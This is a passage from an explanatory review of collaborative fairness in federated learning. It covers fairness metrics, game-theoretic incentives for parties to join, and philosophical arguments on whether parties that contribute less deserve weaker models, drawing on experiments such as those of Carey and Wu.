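| Clearly graded | 70, 85, 87, 89, 91 | 0.99 | 1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Nobody gains | 50, 80, 82, 84, 86 | 1 | 1 | 15.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first outcome, the weakest party has the worst model, so the four pairs that include it are in the right order. The other four parties are in reverse order, which makes six wrong pairs, so tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The fairness score is still 0.96 because the weakest party is far below the others in both contribution and model accuracy, and so largely determines the correlation. The score would pass the significance test for five parties, even though the best contributor has a worse model than three parties that contributed less.

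Neither new measure is sufficient by itself. Tau is 1 in the second outcome, although the parties' models are practically the same. Tau can also change as erratically as the fairness score when differences are tiny. In the earlier three-party example, it moves from 1/3 to −1/3 when 20 test images change sides, and only the Gini mean difference of 0.13 points shows that the models barely differ.

Tau also needs more than a handful of parties. Four parties can be ranked in 24 orders, so chance alone produces a perfect or perfectly reversed order one time in 12, and no result can be significant at the 5% level. With five parties, only a perfect or perfectly reversed order is significant.

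The Gini mean difference has no ideal value, since a larger one may mean only that the server withheld more accuracy. Its meaning also depends on the principle of fairness, because the goal under equal-performance fairness is a small spread between parties, whereas collaborative fairness requires some spread. *FedGA* (2025) builds a fairness scheme on the related Gini coefficient, which is the mean difference divided by twice the average.

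Both measures also have the same weakness as the fairness score: they include the accuracy that parties had before they joined. If nobody gains anything, tau is perfect and the Gini mean difference is the largest in the table, so only the gains show that the collaboration was useless. Tastan and colleagues report the average gain and the standard deviation of the gains. The standard deviation is informative only alongside the average, because it is zero both when everyone gains equally and when nobody gains.

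### What remains of the published claims

The baseline scores don't show that federated averaging is unfair. The argument against it is that equal models are unfair to high contributors, and this doesn't depend on a correlation. High scores on equal data also don't show that a scheme is fair.

Claims about order are better supported when the parties have very different amounts of data. In the repeated tests by Wang and colleagues, CFFL scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on the three image collections and the cosine scheme between 0.91 and 0.95, with little variation between runs. Federated averaging with one extra local epoch scored between −0.20 and 0.15, so the extra epoch alone doesn't explain the graded schemes' high scores. For CFFL, however, this comparison can't separate the effect of grading from that of local gradients, because its parties keep those gradients in every round, not just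 at the end.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Tastan and colleagues set the contributions themselves. They varied how often each of 50 parties took part in training, from about half of the time to always, and correlated this rate with final accuracy:

| Scheme | Score, MNIST | Score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging with a local epoch | 0.12 | 0.11 | 83.73% |
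| Cosine scheme | 0.50 | 0.55 | 55.97% |
| Wu and colleagues' scheme | 0.79 | 0.69 | 82.58% |
| Aequa | 0.98 | 0.99 | 84.59% |

Here the ungraded baseline scores close to zero, as it should, and all three graded schemes score well above the threshold of 0.28. The cosine scheme distinguishes the parties somewhat, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost 28 percentage points lower than the baseline's. Aequa's score is again near-perfect because its server assigned models directly by participation rate.

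A new study could avoid most of these problems by reporting several results together:

- the standalone and final accuracy of every party, from which readers can calculate any other measure;
- the fairness score, Kendall's tau and the Gini mean difference, with their variation over repeated runs;
- the average gain and the smallest gain, which show whether the collaboration helped and whether it left anyone worse off;
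- the same measures for a control in which parties keep their local gradients but the server sends everyone the same update.

The control is the most important addition for schemes that send parties part of a gradient. If a graded scheme scores 0.95 and the control scores 0.90, the parties' own training accounts for most of the score. A scheme that assigns models by standalone accuracy also needs a separate measure of contribution, such as the Shapley value. Otherwise, the study only checks that the server followed its own rule.

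## Does fair reward make parties willing to take part?

Even a scheme that grades models accurately is useless if parties refuse to join it. Papers on graded rewards often argue that grading makes collaboration more attractive, especially to the parties with the most to contribute. This argument combines three claims:

- Strong parties stay away if every party receives the same model.
- Graded models persuade strong parties to join.
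- Graded models do not drive weak parties out.

Most of the evidence comes from game theory, in which researchers make assumptions about how parties value accuracy, data and money, then work out what those parties would do.

### The free-rider problem

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, model a party that decides how much data to collect. More data make its model more accurate, but every record costs money, staff time or privacy. If the party works alone, its net benefit is:

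u = a(m) − c × m

Here m is the number of records, a(m) is the accuracy they produce, and c is the cost of one record in units of accuracy. One simple accuracy curve is a(m) = a_max − 2√(k/m), where k reflects the difficulty of the task. Under this curve, a party training alone does best with (k/c²)^(1/3) records. Beyond that point, another record costs more than the accuracy it adds.

Suppose two banks can reach at most 95% accuracy and k is 2.5. Collecting a record costs one bank the equivalent of 0.005 percentage points of accuracy and the other 0.01. Working alone, the low-cost bank collects 1,000 records and reaches 85%, while the high-cost bank collects 630 and reaches 82.4%.

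If both banks receive the same model, the high-cost bank stops collecting data. Its partner's 1,000 records already give it 85% accuracy, and one more record would add only 0.005 points. The low-cost bank still collects 1,000 records because it gets none from its partner. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with any number of parties, only the one with the lowest cost contributes, and it contributes exactly what it would have collected alone.

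This result only weakly supports the claim that strong parties stay away. The low-cost bank is no better or worse off than if it trained alone, so it has no reason to leave, but a small additional cost, such as legal fees for the contract, would keep it out.

### Withholding accuracy as a threat

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called accuracy shaping, in which the server adjusts each party's accuracy to the amount of data it contributes:

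1. Up to the amount that a party would collect alone, it receives a model trained only on its own data.
2. Beyond that amount, each extra record raises its accuracy by slightly more than the record costs.
3. Once its accuracy reaches that of the model trained on everyone's data, it receives that model.

The table applies this rule to the two banks.

| Arrangement | Records, low-cost bank | Records, high-cost bank | Accuracy | Net benefit, low-cost bank | Net benefit, high-cost bank |
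|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 1,000 | 630 | 85.0% and 82.4% | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Same model for both | 1,000 | 0 | 85.0% for both | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy shaping | 1,885 | 1,332 | 89.4% for both | 80.0 | 76.1 |

The rule more than triples the amount of shared data. Both banks contribute enough to earn the full model, so the server gives neither bank a weaker one. In the paper's example with three or more parties with equal costs, each party collects between 1.5 and 3 times as much as it would alone.

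However, neither bank is better off than it would be alone, because the extra data costs as much as the added accuracy is worth. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in general, and note that the benefit goes to the people who use the model, such as the banks' customers. Accuracy shaping therefore gives parties a reason to collect more data once they have joined, but almost no reason to join.

The terms are also harder on the bank that contributes more, though collaborative fairness would suggest the opposite. That bank has to supply 1,000 records before it gets any benefit, compared with 630 for its partner, and each further record earns it half as much accuracy.

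The threat can work only if parties can choose how much data to collect, and a hospital, for example, can't find more patients with a rare disease. The model also assumes that every record is equally useful to every party, and its main results require the server to know each party's costs.

### When parties need each other's data

Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, drop the assumption that all records are equally useful. In their setting, all parties receive the same trained model. Each party contributes as little data as it can while still keeping the model's error on that party's kind of data below a limit with high probability.

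Two parties can both gain from contributing data when each one's common cases are the other's rare cases. For example, suppose 98% of one bank's loans are business loans and 2% are personal loans, while the other bank has the reverse. Suppose also that each bank needs a model that handles both kinds, and that one example of each kind is enough to learn from. If each bank contributes one record, there is a 96% chance that the two records cover both kinds. If only one bank contributes, it needs 149 records for a 95% chance of covering both.

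Both outcomes can be equilibria. If one bank supplies 149 records, its partner already has what it needs. The first bank can't supply fewer without missing its target, so it keeps taking part as long as the model is worth supplying 149 records for. The banks are equally strong, and either could end up as the free-rider.

In other cases, there may be no equilibrium in which parties settle on fixed contributions, and even the equilibrium with the smallest total contribution can require far more than full cooperation would, with no upper limit on the ratio. These results show that giving all parties equal models can lead to wasteful contributions, but not that strong parties refuse to join.

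### Rewards that scale with the Shapley value

*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* treats each party's data as fixed and asks how good a model it should receive. The 2020 paper introduced the reward formula that Sim and colleagues later applied to parties with different levels of privacy:

r_i = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v(N)

As before, φ is a party's Shapley value, and lowering the power ρ brings every reward closer to v(N), the value of the full group's model. In the earlier two-party example, the parties are worth 40 and 50 alone and 55 together, and their Shapley values are 22.5 and 32.5. The table shows their rewards for different values of ρ.

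| Power ρ | Weaker party's reward | Weaker party's gain | Stronger party's reward | Stronger party's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1 | −1.9 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.866 | 40.0 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 45.8 | 5.8 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 51.1 | 11.1 | 55 | 5 |
| 0 | 55 | 15 | 55 | 5 |

If rewards are strictly proportional to Shapley values (ρ = 1), the weaker party receives a model worth 38.1, less than the 40 it can reach alone. This violates individual rationality, so the party would do better to leave. The paper gives a similar example in which the two parties can reach 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, and the weaker party's reward is 4.8, less than the 5 it can reach alone.

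Lowering ρ to at most log(40/55) / log(22.5/32.5), or 0.866, lets the weaker party do at least as well as it would alone. With more parties, the server calculates this limit for each one and uses the lowest.

In practice, the weaker party would receive a model worth at least 40, not 38.1, because the paper's method for weakening a model adds noise to the other parties' data but leaves the party's own data intact. But a party that receives 40 still gains nothing from sharing its data.

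The required power ρ also depends on how the server measures contribution. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* uses the same reward formula with its own measure, which gives these two parties contributions of 0.05 and 0.1875. Strict proportion would then give the weaker party a reward of just 14.7, and ρ could be no higher than 0.24.

Even when a scheme is individually rational, so that no party would do better alone, several parties can still gain by leaving together. In one of the 2020 paper's tests, one party's data covered the full range of an input, while each of the other two covered half. Every party gained from strictly proportional rewards, but the two with half the range could have done better by collaborating only with each other. The scheme had to lower ρ further to remove this incentive.

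The guarantee also applies to information gain, the paper's measure of value, rather than to accuracy. On the records of diabetes patients and Californian house prices, a party's predictions got worse about 15% of the time even though its reward had higher information gain.

The last two columns of the table show a more basic problem with the claim that grading attracts strong parties. The stronger party receives a model worth 55 whatever the value of ρ, so grading doesn't improve its model. If it cares only about its own accuracy, it has no reason to prefer graded models to equal ones.

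### When a rival's better model is a loss

Grading can matter to a strong party if it competes with the others. The 2020 paper mentions that parties may hold back their data for fear of losing a competitive edge, but its reward formula doesn't account for this fear.

To include competition in the two-party example, suppose that a party's benefit falls by λ points for each point its rival's model improves, where λ = 0 means the parties do not compete. The stronger party's net gain from joining is then its own 5-point gain minus λ times the weaker party's gain, and the weaker party's net gain is its own gain minus 5λ.

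| Strength of competition λ | Stronger party, equal models | Weaker party, equal models | Stronger party, ρ = 0.5 | Weaker party, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | −13.0 | 9.0 | −1.9 | −0.2 |

When competition is weak, both parties gain from equal models, and grading mainly gives the weaker party a less accurate one. If λ is above 1/3, the stronger party refuses equal models but may accept graded ones, as supporters of grading claim. The example of the largest bank describes this case.

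If λ is above 1, no grading can satisfy both parties. Each point the weaker party gains hurts the stronger one more than a point of its own helps, so the stronger party wants the weaker one to gain less than 5 points. For the same reason, the weaker party wants to gain more than 5.

The case for grading therefore depends on how strongly the parties compete. Two hospitals in different countries may have a λ close to 0, while two banks that lend to the same businesses may have a λ well above 1/3. These values are illustrative, and the model assumes that accuracy is all that matters.

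Competition can also give a party a reason to join and then send updates that damage its rivals' models, a problem that grading does not directly address. Even parties that care only about their own accuracy may manipulate their updates if their data differ, because a shared model can't suit all of them equally well.

### Keeping weaker parties

To avoid discouraging weaker parties, the scheme in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* lets them catch up eventually. It is designed for organisations that collect data continuously and has two phases:

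1. The server measures contributions until the scores stabilise. No party receives a graded reward during this phase, which was about a fifth as long as the second one in the experiments.
2. In each later round, the server draws some of the parties at random, favouring those with higher contributions. These parties receive the latest model and train it on their new data.

An equalising coefficient β controls how strongly the server favours high contributors. If the server picks a party in half of the rounds, that party's model is one round old on average, compared with nine rounds if the server picks it in a tenth of them. As the shared model converges, old versions differ less from the newest one, so all parties end up with about equally good models.

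In the main experiments, 30 parties had images with different amounts of noise. The table shows accuracy averaged over all of training, which is why the figures are low.

| Method | MNIST, average party | MNIST, worst party | CIFAR-10, average party | CIFAR-10, worst party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 48.1% | 27.9% | 15.3% | 13.1% |
| Federated averaging | 48.3% | 47.8% | 16.6% | 16.5% |
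| Cosine scheme | 48.5% | 43.7% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Two-phase scheme | 61.1% | 60.3% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The worst party did much better than it would have alone, so it had little reason to leave. But the differences between parties were tiny. On MNIST, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.2 percentage points, even though the correlation between data quality and results was 0.65. A bank that refuses to give its rivals a model as good as its own would hardly be satisfied with such a small lead. The scheme's higher accuracy probably comes from training more often on good data, not from withholding models.

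A party may also leave before training ends. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) compared parties' benefits in each round with what they could achieve by training alone. Under an existing scheme with payments between parties, 79% to 100% of the parties had a cumulative loss at round 200. The shared model starts from random parameters, so at first it is much worse than a finished standalone model.

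Meghrazi and colleagues prove that the whole collaboration can collapse if each party may reduce its contribution when its losses exceed a limit. This happens because parties reach the limit before the model becomes useful. With low limits, contributions fell to zero in 56 of 57 runs.

They instead announce in advance a grace period during which the limit does not apply. Each party also trains its own last layer, which adapts the shared model to its data. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, where parties had very different mixtures of classes, parties did at least as well as they would have alone in 88% of cases after the grace period, compared with 14% under the original scheme.

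These figures may overstate the temptation to leave, since a party can keep using its standalone model until the shared one is ready. But the research shows that a scheme can become more attractive without deliberately weakening anyone's model. It also shows a limit that no reward scheme can overcome, which is that a party may stay out because the others can't improve its model. In the hardest MNIST setting, some parties already had perfect accuracy alone, and the success rate was only 43%.

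### Money instead of accuracy

Payments can make taking part worthwhile for a party when even the best model isn't enough. In the two-party example, the stronger party gains only 5 points from the best possible model. If it considers sharing its data as bad as losing 8 points, it will stay out however much the server weakens its partner's model. But if both parties receive the best model, the weaker one gains 15 points and could pay the stronger one the equivalent of 5, which would leave both better off.

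Supporters of model rewards object to payments for several reasons. The 2020 paper argues that hospitals and similar parties mainly want better models, that there may be no clear source of revenue to pay them from, and that some parties with valuable data can't afford to take part if they have to pay. Wu and colleagues add that contributions are hard to price and that payment after training comes late, so parties may abandon the collaboration. Sim and colleagues suggest that a scheme could combine money and models if the parties knew the exchange rate between the two.

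Whoever pays the parties also has to decide what to reward. Procaccia and colleagues propose that a planner tell each party how much data to contribute and reimburse its costs, so that a party can't gain by misdescribing its data. Someone has to fund the reimbursements, though the planner can recover some of the money through fixed fees. In *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025) have the organiser pay parties to make their mixture of classes more like a reference mixture. This could encourage a clinic to collect the cases it lacks, but it also discourages unusual data, even when the other parties need them.

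The mechanism in *You Get What You Give* (2025) aims for reciprocity, meaning that each party's benefit matches its contribution. It redistributes money so that every party's accuracy plus its payment equals its Shapley value. The payments add up to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside funding.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compared this Shapley mechanism with one that maximises total welfare, the sum of all parties' accuracies minus their costs. They prove that the Shapley mechanism makes at least one party contribute more than is best for the group, unless some party contributes nothing or all it can. The Shapley value averages over small groups, in which an extra record is worth more than in the full group. Parties therefore keep collecting data after the benefit to the group no longer justifies the cost.

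The Shapley mechanism can also make parties unwilling to take part when their data differ. Suppose a specialist clinic's model reaches 60 points of accuracy with its own data, 60 with a general hospital's data and 70 with both, while the clinic's data are useless to the hospital. The clinic's data add 60 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so its Shapley value is (60 + 10) / 2 = 35. It would receive a model worth 70 and pay the hospital the equivalent of 35, leaving a net benefit of 35. The clinic would refuse because it could have 60 by training alone, even though the payment is fair in the sense of matching benefit to contribution.

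The welfare mechanism avoids this as long as no party's data harm the others, but its rewards are not reciprocal. In two examples with three different parties, the least favoured party received 80% and 68% of its Shapley value, while the most favoured received 139% and 338%. A party whose data harm the others on balance ends up worse off under this mechanism than alone, which encourages it to leave.

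Alkarmi and colleagues also trained models on MNIST with three parties that had 400 images each. At the lower data cost, all three did better together than alone under both mechanisms. At ten times that cost, some would have done better alone under the Shapley mechanism. This is surprising because the paper proves that parties with similar data, like these, should not want to leave. The proof assumes a smooth accuracy curve, which real training may not follow.

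A Shapley-based payment can match benefits to contributions exactly and still give a party good reason to leave. Graded models have the same weakness when ρ is too high.

### What real organisations do

Most papers on incentives assume that participation is a problem rather than measuring it. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, for instance, say that offering no incentives significantly reduces participation, but give no figures. *RealFM* reports that its mechanism, designed to increase participation and prevent free-riding, yields up to seven times as much contributed data as other mechanisms. That figure depends on a model of how devices value accuracy, so it doesn't show how hospitals or banks would respond.

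Karimireddy and colleagues point out that data sharing is already common in genomics research and is spreading among hospitals. These examples show that organisations collaborate, but they don't show whether those with the most data stayed away.

The interviews that Kuo and colleagues held between May and September 2025 provide more direct evidence. However, only four of the 21 interviewees, two in healthcare and two in finance, worked for organisations that own data and would have to decide whether to join. Ten worked for software and infrastructure providers, and seven were researchers. All 21 had experience with federated learning, so the interviews probably underrepresent organisations that rejected it early on.

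Kuo and colleagues found that projects most often fail when organisations negotiate over infrastructure costs, privacy and incentives. This supports the idea that rewards matter, but a better reward formula would not remove the other obstacles. Some organisations have never heard of federated learning, and others can't identify a business use for it. One interviewee from a healthcare platform described the main bottlenecks as organisational or contractual.

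To address unequal contributions, the same interviewee suggested requiring parties to have similar amounts of training data. This would partly answer the largest bank's objection without deliberately giving any party a weaker model. But it would exclude small hospitals and banks, which often need collaboration most.

None of these studies observed organisations choosing between graded and equal models. Researchers could test this directly by offering graded models to some groups of organisations and equal models to similar groups before they commit, then recording which organisations join, how much data they contribute and which ones leave. Until then, the claim that grading attracts strong parties rests on assumptions about how much they mind helping their rivals.

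## Should a party with less data receive a worse model?

Giving less accurate models to parties that contribute less might be fair even if it encouraged nobody to join. To consider fairness separately from incentives, suppose that every party will join and that the model it receives won't affect how much it contributes. Unequal models are then justified only if a party that contributes less deserves a less accurate one.

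The parties are unlikely to agree on this. Xu, Nanda and Liang (2023), in *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Fair Participation in Federated Learning*, observe that parties with abundant resources typically want rewards to match contributions, while those with few want a model that serves everyone equally well. John Stuart Mill described a similar dispute among the communists of his time in *Utilitarianism*. Some wanted to divide the products of joint work equally, some wanted to give most to the neediest, and others thought that those who worked harder or produced more could claim more. Mill thought each group could plausibly appeal to natural justice.

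### Desert, equality, priority and utility

The case for rewarding contribution rests on desert and reciprocity. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill writes that people deserve good from those to whom they have done good. If a large hospital's data raise a small hospital's accuracy from 75% to 90%, the small hospital owes the large one something in return. A party that takes the model and deliberately gives nothing back exploits the others, who can reasonably object even if they lose nothing.

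Reciprocity can also support equal models. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes a view that all contributors should get equal shares of what they produce together, unless someone has a special claim to it. This view would give a small hospital the full model and a free-rider nothing. It applies here only if a larger contribution does not count as a special claim, and supporters of grading believe that it does.

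A third principle gives priority to whoever is worst off. John Rawls's difference principle permits inequality only if it makes the least advantaged better off than they would be under strict equality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Distributive Justice*). On Parfit's related Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. By this standard, ten extra points of accuracy matter more if they go to a hospital at 70% than to one at 85%.

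Rawls's principles of justice concern the basic structure of society, not contracts between a few hospitals. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) leaves open whether such principles can justify fairness measures in local settings. They fit a national hospital network better than a group of competing banks.

Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit. Since copying a model costs almost nothing, they would give everyone the best one. Suppose the best model a large and a small hospital can train together is 90% accurate:

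| Outcome | Large hospital | Small hospital | Principles that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get the full model | 90% | 90% | Equality, priority, utility |
| Graded models | 90% | 80% | Reward by contribution |
| Both get a weaker model | 80% | 80% | None (equality ranks it level with the first if nothing else counts) |

Even desert supports grading only on a particular interpretation. Parfit distinguishes comparative justice, which depends on how others fare, from giving people what they deserve, which depends only on facts about them. The large hospital gets a 90% model in both of the first two rows, so weakening the small hospital's copy gives the large one nothing more. Defending the second row requires arguing either that the large hospital deserves to be ahead or that the small one deserves no more than 80%. The duty to return good for good implies neither, and the small hospital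 could fulfil that duty with money, public credit or help with the work.

### Luck and choice

A party's contribution depends on how much data it has and how much it agrees to share. The amount it has may be luck, while sharing is usually more of a choice. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, argues that paying people in proportion to their work is fair only to the extent that they can choose how much they do. When the amount depends on natural strength or capacity, he calls proportional pay "giving to those who have".

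Parfit draws finer distinctions among the sources of inequality. In cases of productive luck, people work equally hard and equally well, but some have richer soil or a sea with more fish. A rural hospital has bad productive luck if it examines its patients as carefully as a city hospital but sees far fewer of them. A hospital whose staff label scans more thoroughly contributes more through effort, and one that releases more of its gradients contributes more by choice. According to Parfit, most egalitarians are not concerned about inequalities that result from choice.

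The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* classifies liberal theories by what they treat as morally arbitrary, such as people's preferences, abilities or land holdings. The number of patients who live near a hospital resembles a land holding, so under a theory that treats land holdings as arbitrary, a hospital probably could not claim a better model because of its location.

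Parfit points out a limit to this argument. If an advantage has an arbitrary cause, the person who has it may have no claim to keep it, but it does not follow that anyone should remove it. The large hospital's luck therefore undermines its claim to a better model, but the small hospital's claim to an equal one needs support from another principle, such as equality, priority or utility.

Luck and choice are also hard to separate in practice. A large dataset may reflect years of expensive collection, and a low sharing level may reflect privacy law. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with a network of three hospitals that want to classify brain tumours. They match a different principle to each explanation of why the hospitals' data differ:

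- If one hospital is rural and sees few patients, the others should help it, as the difference principle suggests.
- If it has had too little funding for good scanners, the model should work equally well everywhere.
- If it had the same funding but chose to spend less on image quality, the model should favour the hospitals that made the effort.
- If each region has different types of tumour, the network should aim for the highest overall accuracy.

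A server can't distinguish an underfunded hospital from one that chose to save money unless someone examines their budgets, because both might send updates computed from similarly blurred scans.

### A rural hospital that shares everything

Suppose a rural hospital has 600 records and a sharing level of 1, while a large hospital has 30,000 records and a sharing level of 0.1. Their standalone accuracies are 75% and 90%. The table compares them on several measures, including the sum that Lyu and colleagues used in 2019 for parties with different sharing levels.

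| Measure | Rural hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Records held | 600 | 30,000 |
| Artificial samples released | 600 | 3,000 |
| Standalone accuracy | 75% | 90% |
| Sharing level | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of sharing levels plus share of accuracies | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The large hospital contributes more on the first three measures, and the rural hospital contributes more on the last two. If their final accuracies are 85% and 92%, the fairness score is 1 when contribution is measured by standalone accuracy and −1 when it is measured by the sum. The 2019 experiments never varied both at once, so they don't show which measure applies.

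If parties are responsible only for their choices, their reward should depend on how much of their data they share, regardless of how much they have. On this view, the rural hospital should get the full model because it has given all it can. If either hospital deserves a weaker model, it is the large one, which has held back nine tenths of what it could release. The standard score does not follow this view, because both versions count standalone accuracy towards contribution.

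The large hospital could reply that it released five times as many samples and gained only two points of accuracy, while the rural hospital gained ten. This reply is based on the benefit the large hospital gave, while the case for the rural hospital is based on the share of its own data that it gave. Both are common views of what makes someone deserving. Mill's *Utilitarianism* supports the first by emphasising the good a person has done, and his *Principles of Political Economy* supports the second by emphasising choice. Pejo found that the benefit also depends on which quality of the model one measures.

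Rewarding the sharing level alone would be easy to exploit, because a party with ten useless records could release all of them and get the best model. A workable rule would have to check that a party has made a reasonable effort with the data available to it, and then grade the party only on what it chose to withhold.

### Withholding a model that costs nothing to copy

A well-known objection to equality is that it can be achieved by making people worse off. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level improves things in one respect, although nobody benefits. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and gives the example of blinding the sighted, which would not help the blind. Some egalitarians reply that the outcome would still be worse on balance. Parfit (2012) answers that their view remains implausible because it implies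 that the outcome is better in one respect.

The problem also occurs in machine learning. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), many measures meant to reduce gaps between demographic groups make every group worse off, or lower the better-performing groups to the level of the others.

If a server has a 90% model and gives the small hospital an 80% one, the hospital loses accuracy and nobody gains. People who reject levelling down because it creates an equality that benefits nobody should therefore be wary of grading models too. The exception is a party that competes with the others, like the largest bank, which can gain when they get worse models.

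The usual reply is that the threat of a worse model makes parties contribute, which benefits everyone. In this argument, contributions are no longer fixed. In the earlier example of accuracy shaping with two banks, the server never had to carry out the threat. Mill defends proportional pay on similar grounds. He calls it "highly expedient" as a compromise with the selfishness that existing institutions encouraged, but unjust where differences in work have natural causes.

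The difference principle could accept grading on these grounds. If equal models led the large hospital to withhold everything, leaving the rural hospital at 75%, then graded models that gave the rural hospital 85% would be better for the worst-off party. But the threat can justify only certain kinds of grading:

- It can influence how much a hospital shares or how carefully it labels scans, but not how many patients live nearby. It therefore supports grading by sharing rather than by size.
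- It works best when the server rarely has to carry it out. If small hospitals receive weak models in every collaboration, they bear the cost of a threat that isn't changing their behaviour.
- As with penalties for adding noise, it can affect only future contributions. Carrying it out after training ends makes sense only if the parties will work together again or the server needs to keep its word.

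### Patients and customers

A weaker diagnostic model mainly harms a hospital's patients. If a hospital examines 1,000 patients a year with a model that is 80% accurate instead of 90%, about 100 more of them get a wrong result. These patients did not choose how much data the hospital shared, so they don't deserve worse diagnoses even if the hospital deserves a worse model for withholding data.

In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi object that schemes that give weak models to low contributors ignore the structural barriers those parties may face, such as a lack of money, equipment or data, and that the harm ultimately falls on the patient or customer. In their view, collaborative fairness often protects the system from free-riders rather than protecting the people it serves. They classify free-riding as a security problem because security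 researchers often acknowledge that a defence can exclude an honest party by mistake, whereas fairness schemes tend to present the exclusion as deserved.

They also found that research on collaborative fairness rarely examines the settings it uses as motivation. Of 26 papers on the subject, five were grounded in real use cases and three more offered motivating examples. Only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. (These 26 papers are about a fifth of the 121, although the review elsewhere puts the share at almost a third.)

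The review does not measure harm to patients, and its objection depends on what one compares the weak model with. If the rural hospital's model is 75% accurate when trained alone and 80% accurate after a graded collaboration, its patients are better off than if it had never joined. They are worse off only compared with the 90% model that the server could have supplied. People who see a large moral difference between harming someone and failing to help will find this shortfall less serious. But a patient whose tumour the better model would have detected still has a strong complaint, because supplying that model would have cost almost nothing.

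Taik and colleagues accept that rewarding contribution may seem reasonable between companies with similar power, but it can still affect other people. In their example of several banks training a fraud-detection model, rewards for contribution could penalise banks that serve minority populations, and those banks' customers would have more legitimate payments blocked or more fraud go undetected.

Counting people instead of parties does not always favour small hospitals. When hospitals' data differ, making a single shared model more accurate for one may make it less accurate for another. If the large hospital has 30,000 patients and the rural one has 600, a change that lowers accuracy by one percentage point at the large hospital causes 300 more errors, while a ten-point drop at the rural hospital causes only 60. A utilitarian would accept the loss to the rural hospital, but someone who gives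 priority to the worst off might not.

### Four principles in one framework

Carey and Wu built a method that can pursue any of the four principles with a single shared model. The server minimises a weighted total of the parties' errors:

Σ v_i^γ × H_i^p

H_i is the model's error on party i's data. The weight v_i is the average uncertainty of a model the party first trains alone, used as a measure of how poor its data is. Setting γ to 1 gives more weight to parties with poor data, and −1 gives more to parties with good data. A larger exponent p makes large errors count more. For the difference principle, Carey and Wu used γ = 1 and p = 6, so doubling a party's error multiplies its term in the total by 64. For desert, γ is 0 and each party has its own exponent, which depends on the quality of its data.

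They tested the method with five parties on handwritten digits and on traffic signs. The party with the best data had 19 batches of clear images and one of ambiguous images, and the party with the worst data had the reverse. The experiment therefore varies the quality of the data, not the amount. The table shows these two parties' accuracy in per cent. Its figures for utility come from the setting with the highest overall accuracy on each dataset.

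| Method | Digits, worst data | Digits, best data | Signs, worst data | Signs, best data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 91.00 | 96.39 | 89.44 | 98.05 |
| Federated averaging | 87.33 | 96.00 | 93.63 | 97.10 |
| Equality | 90.10 | 93.70 | 97.93 | 97.63 |
| Difference principle | 86.60 | 90.00 | 87.50 | 75.13 |
| Utility | 82.07 | 96.17 | 97.76 | 97.67 |
| Desert | 64.70 | 95.60 | 46.27 | 98.33 |

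In the desert setting, the party with the worst data lost about 23 points of accuracy on digits and 47 on signs compared with federated averaging, and it would have done far better on both by training alone. The party with the best data, which the penalty was meant to reward, gained 1.2 points on signs but lost 0.4 on digits.

Carey and Wu nevertheless count these results as a success, because they judge whether parties get what they deserve by the correlation between a party's uncertainty and its accuracy, where −1 is ideal. On digits, that correlation improved only from −0.90 under federated averaging to −0.93, while one party lost 23 points.

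The difference principle requires an actual benefit to the worst-off party, but the setting named after it left the party with the worst data less accurate than federated averaging did on both datasets. Carey and Wu measure success by subtracting the other parties' average change from that party's change, so the result can look good even when that party loses accuracy, as long as the others lose more. On signs, it lost 6.1 points and the others lost 14.4 on average, which is levelling down. An older method in the same comparison, which trains for whichever party currently has the largest error, did benefit the party with the worst data, raising its accuracy to 91.20% on digits and 95.70% on signs. The equality setting also benefited that party.

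Equality and utility hardly conflicted on signs, where both settings gave each of the two parties almost 98% accuracy and a better model than federated averaging did. On digits, the utility setting lowered the accuracy of the party with the worst data by about five points. Carey and Wu leave the choice of principle to the people who run the collaboration, but these results show that those people should check each party's accuracy rather than rely on a setting's name.

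### Rewarding contribution without weakening models

Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023) pursued both kinds of fairness at once in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*. Their method, FedCE, gives all hospitals the same model but measures what each contributes. A hospital scores highly if its update points in a different direction from the others' and a model built without that update performs badly on the hospital's data. The server gives high scorers more weight in the shared model. Unusual data therefore raise a hospital's score, whereas they lower it under the cosine scheme.

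Jiang and colleagues tested FedCE on outlining parts of the eye in photographs from six sources and the prostate in scans from six institutions. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is 100 if the model's outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap.

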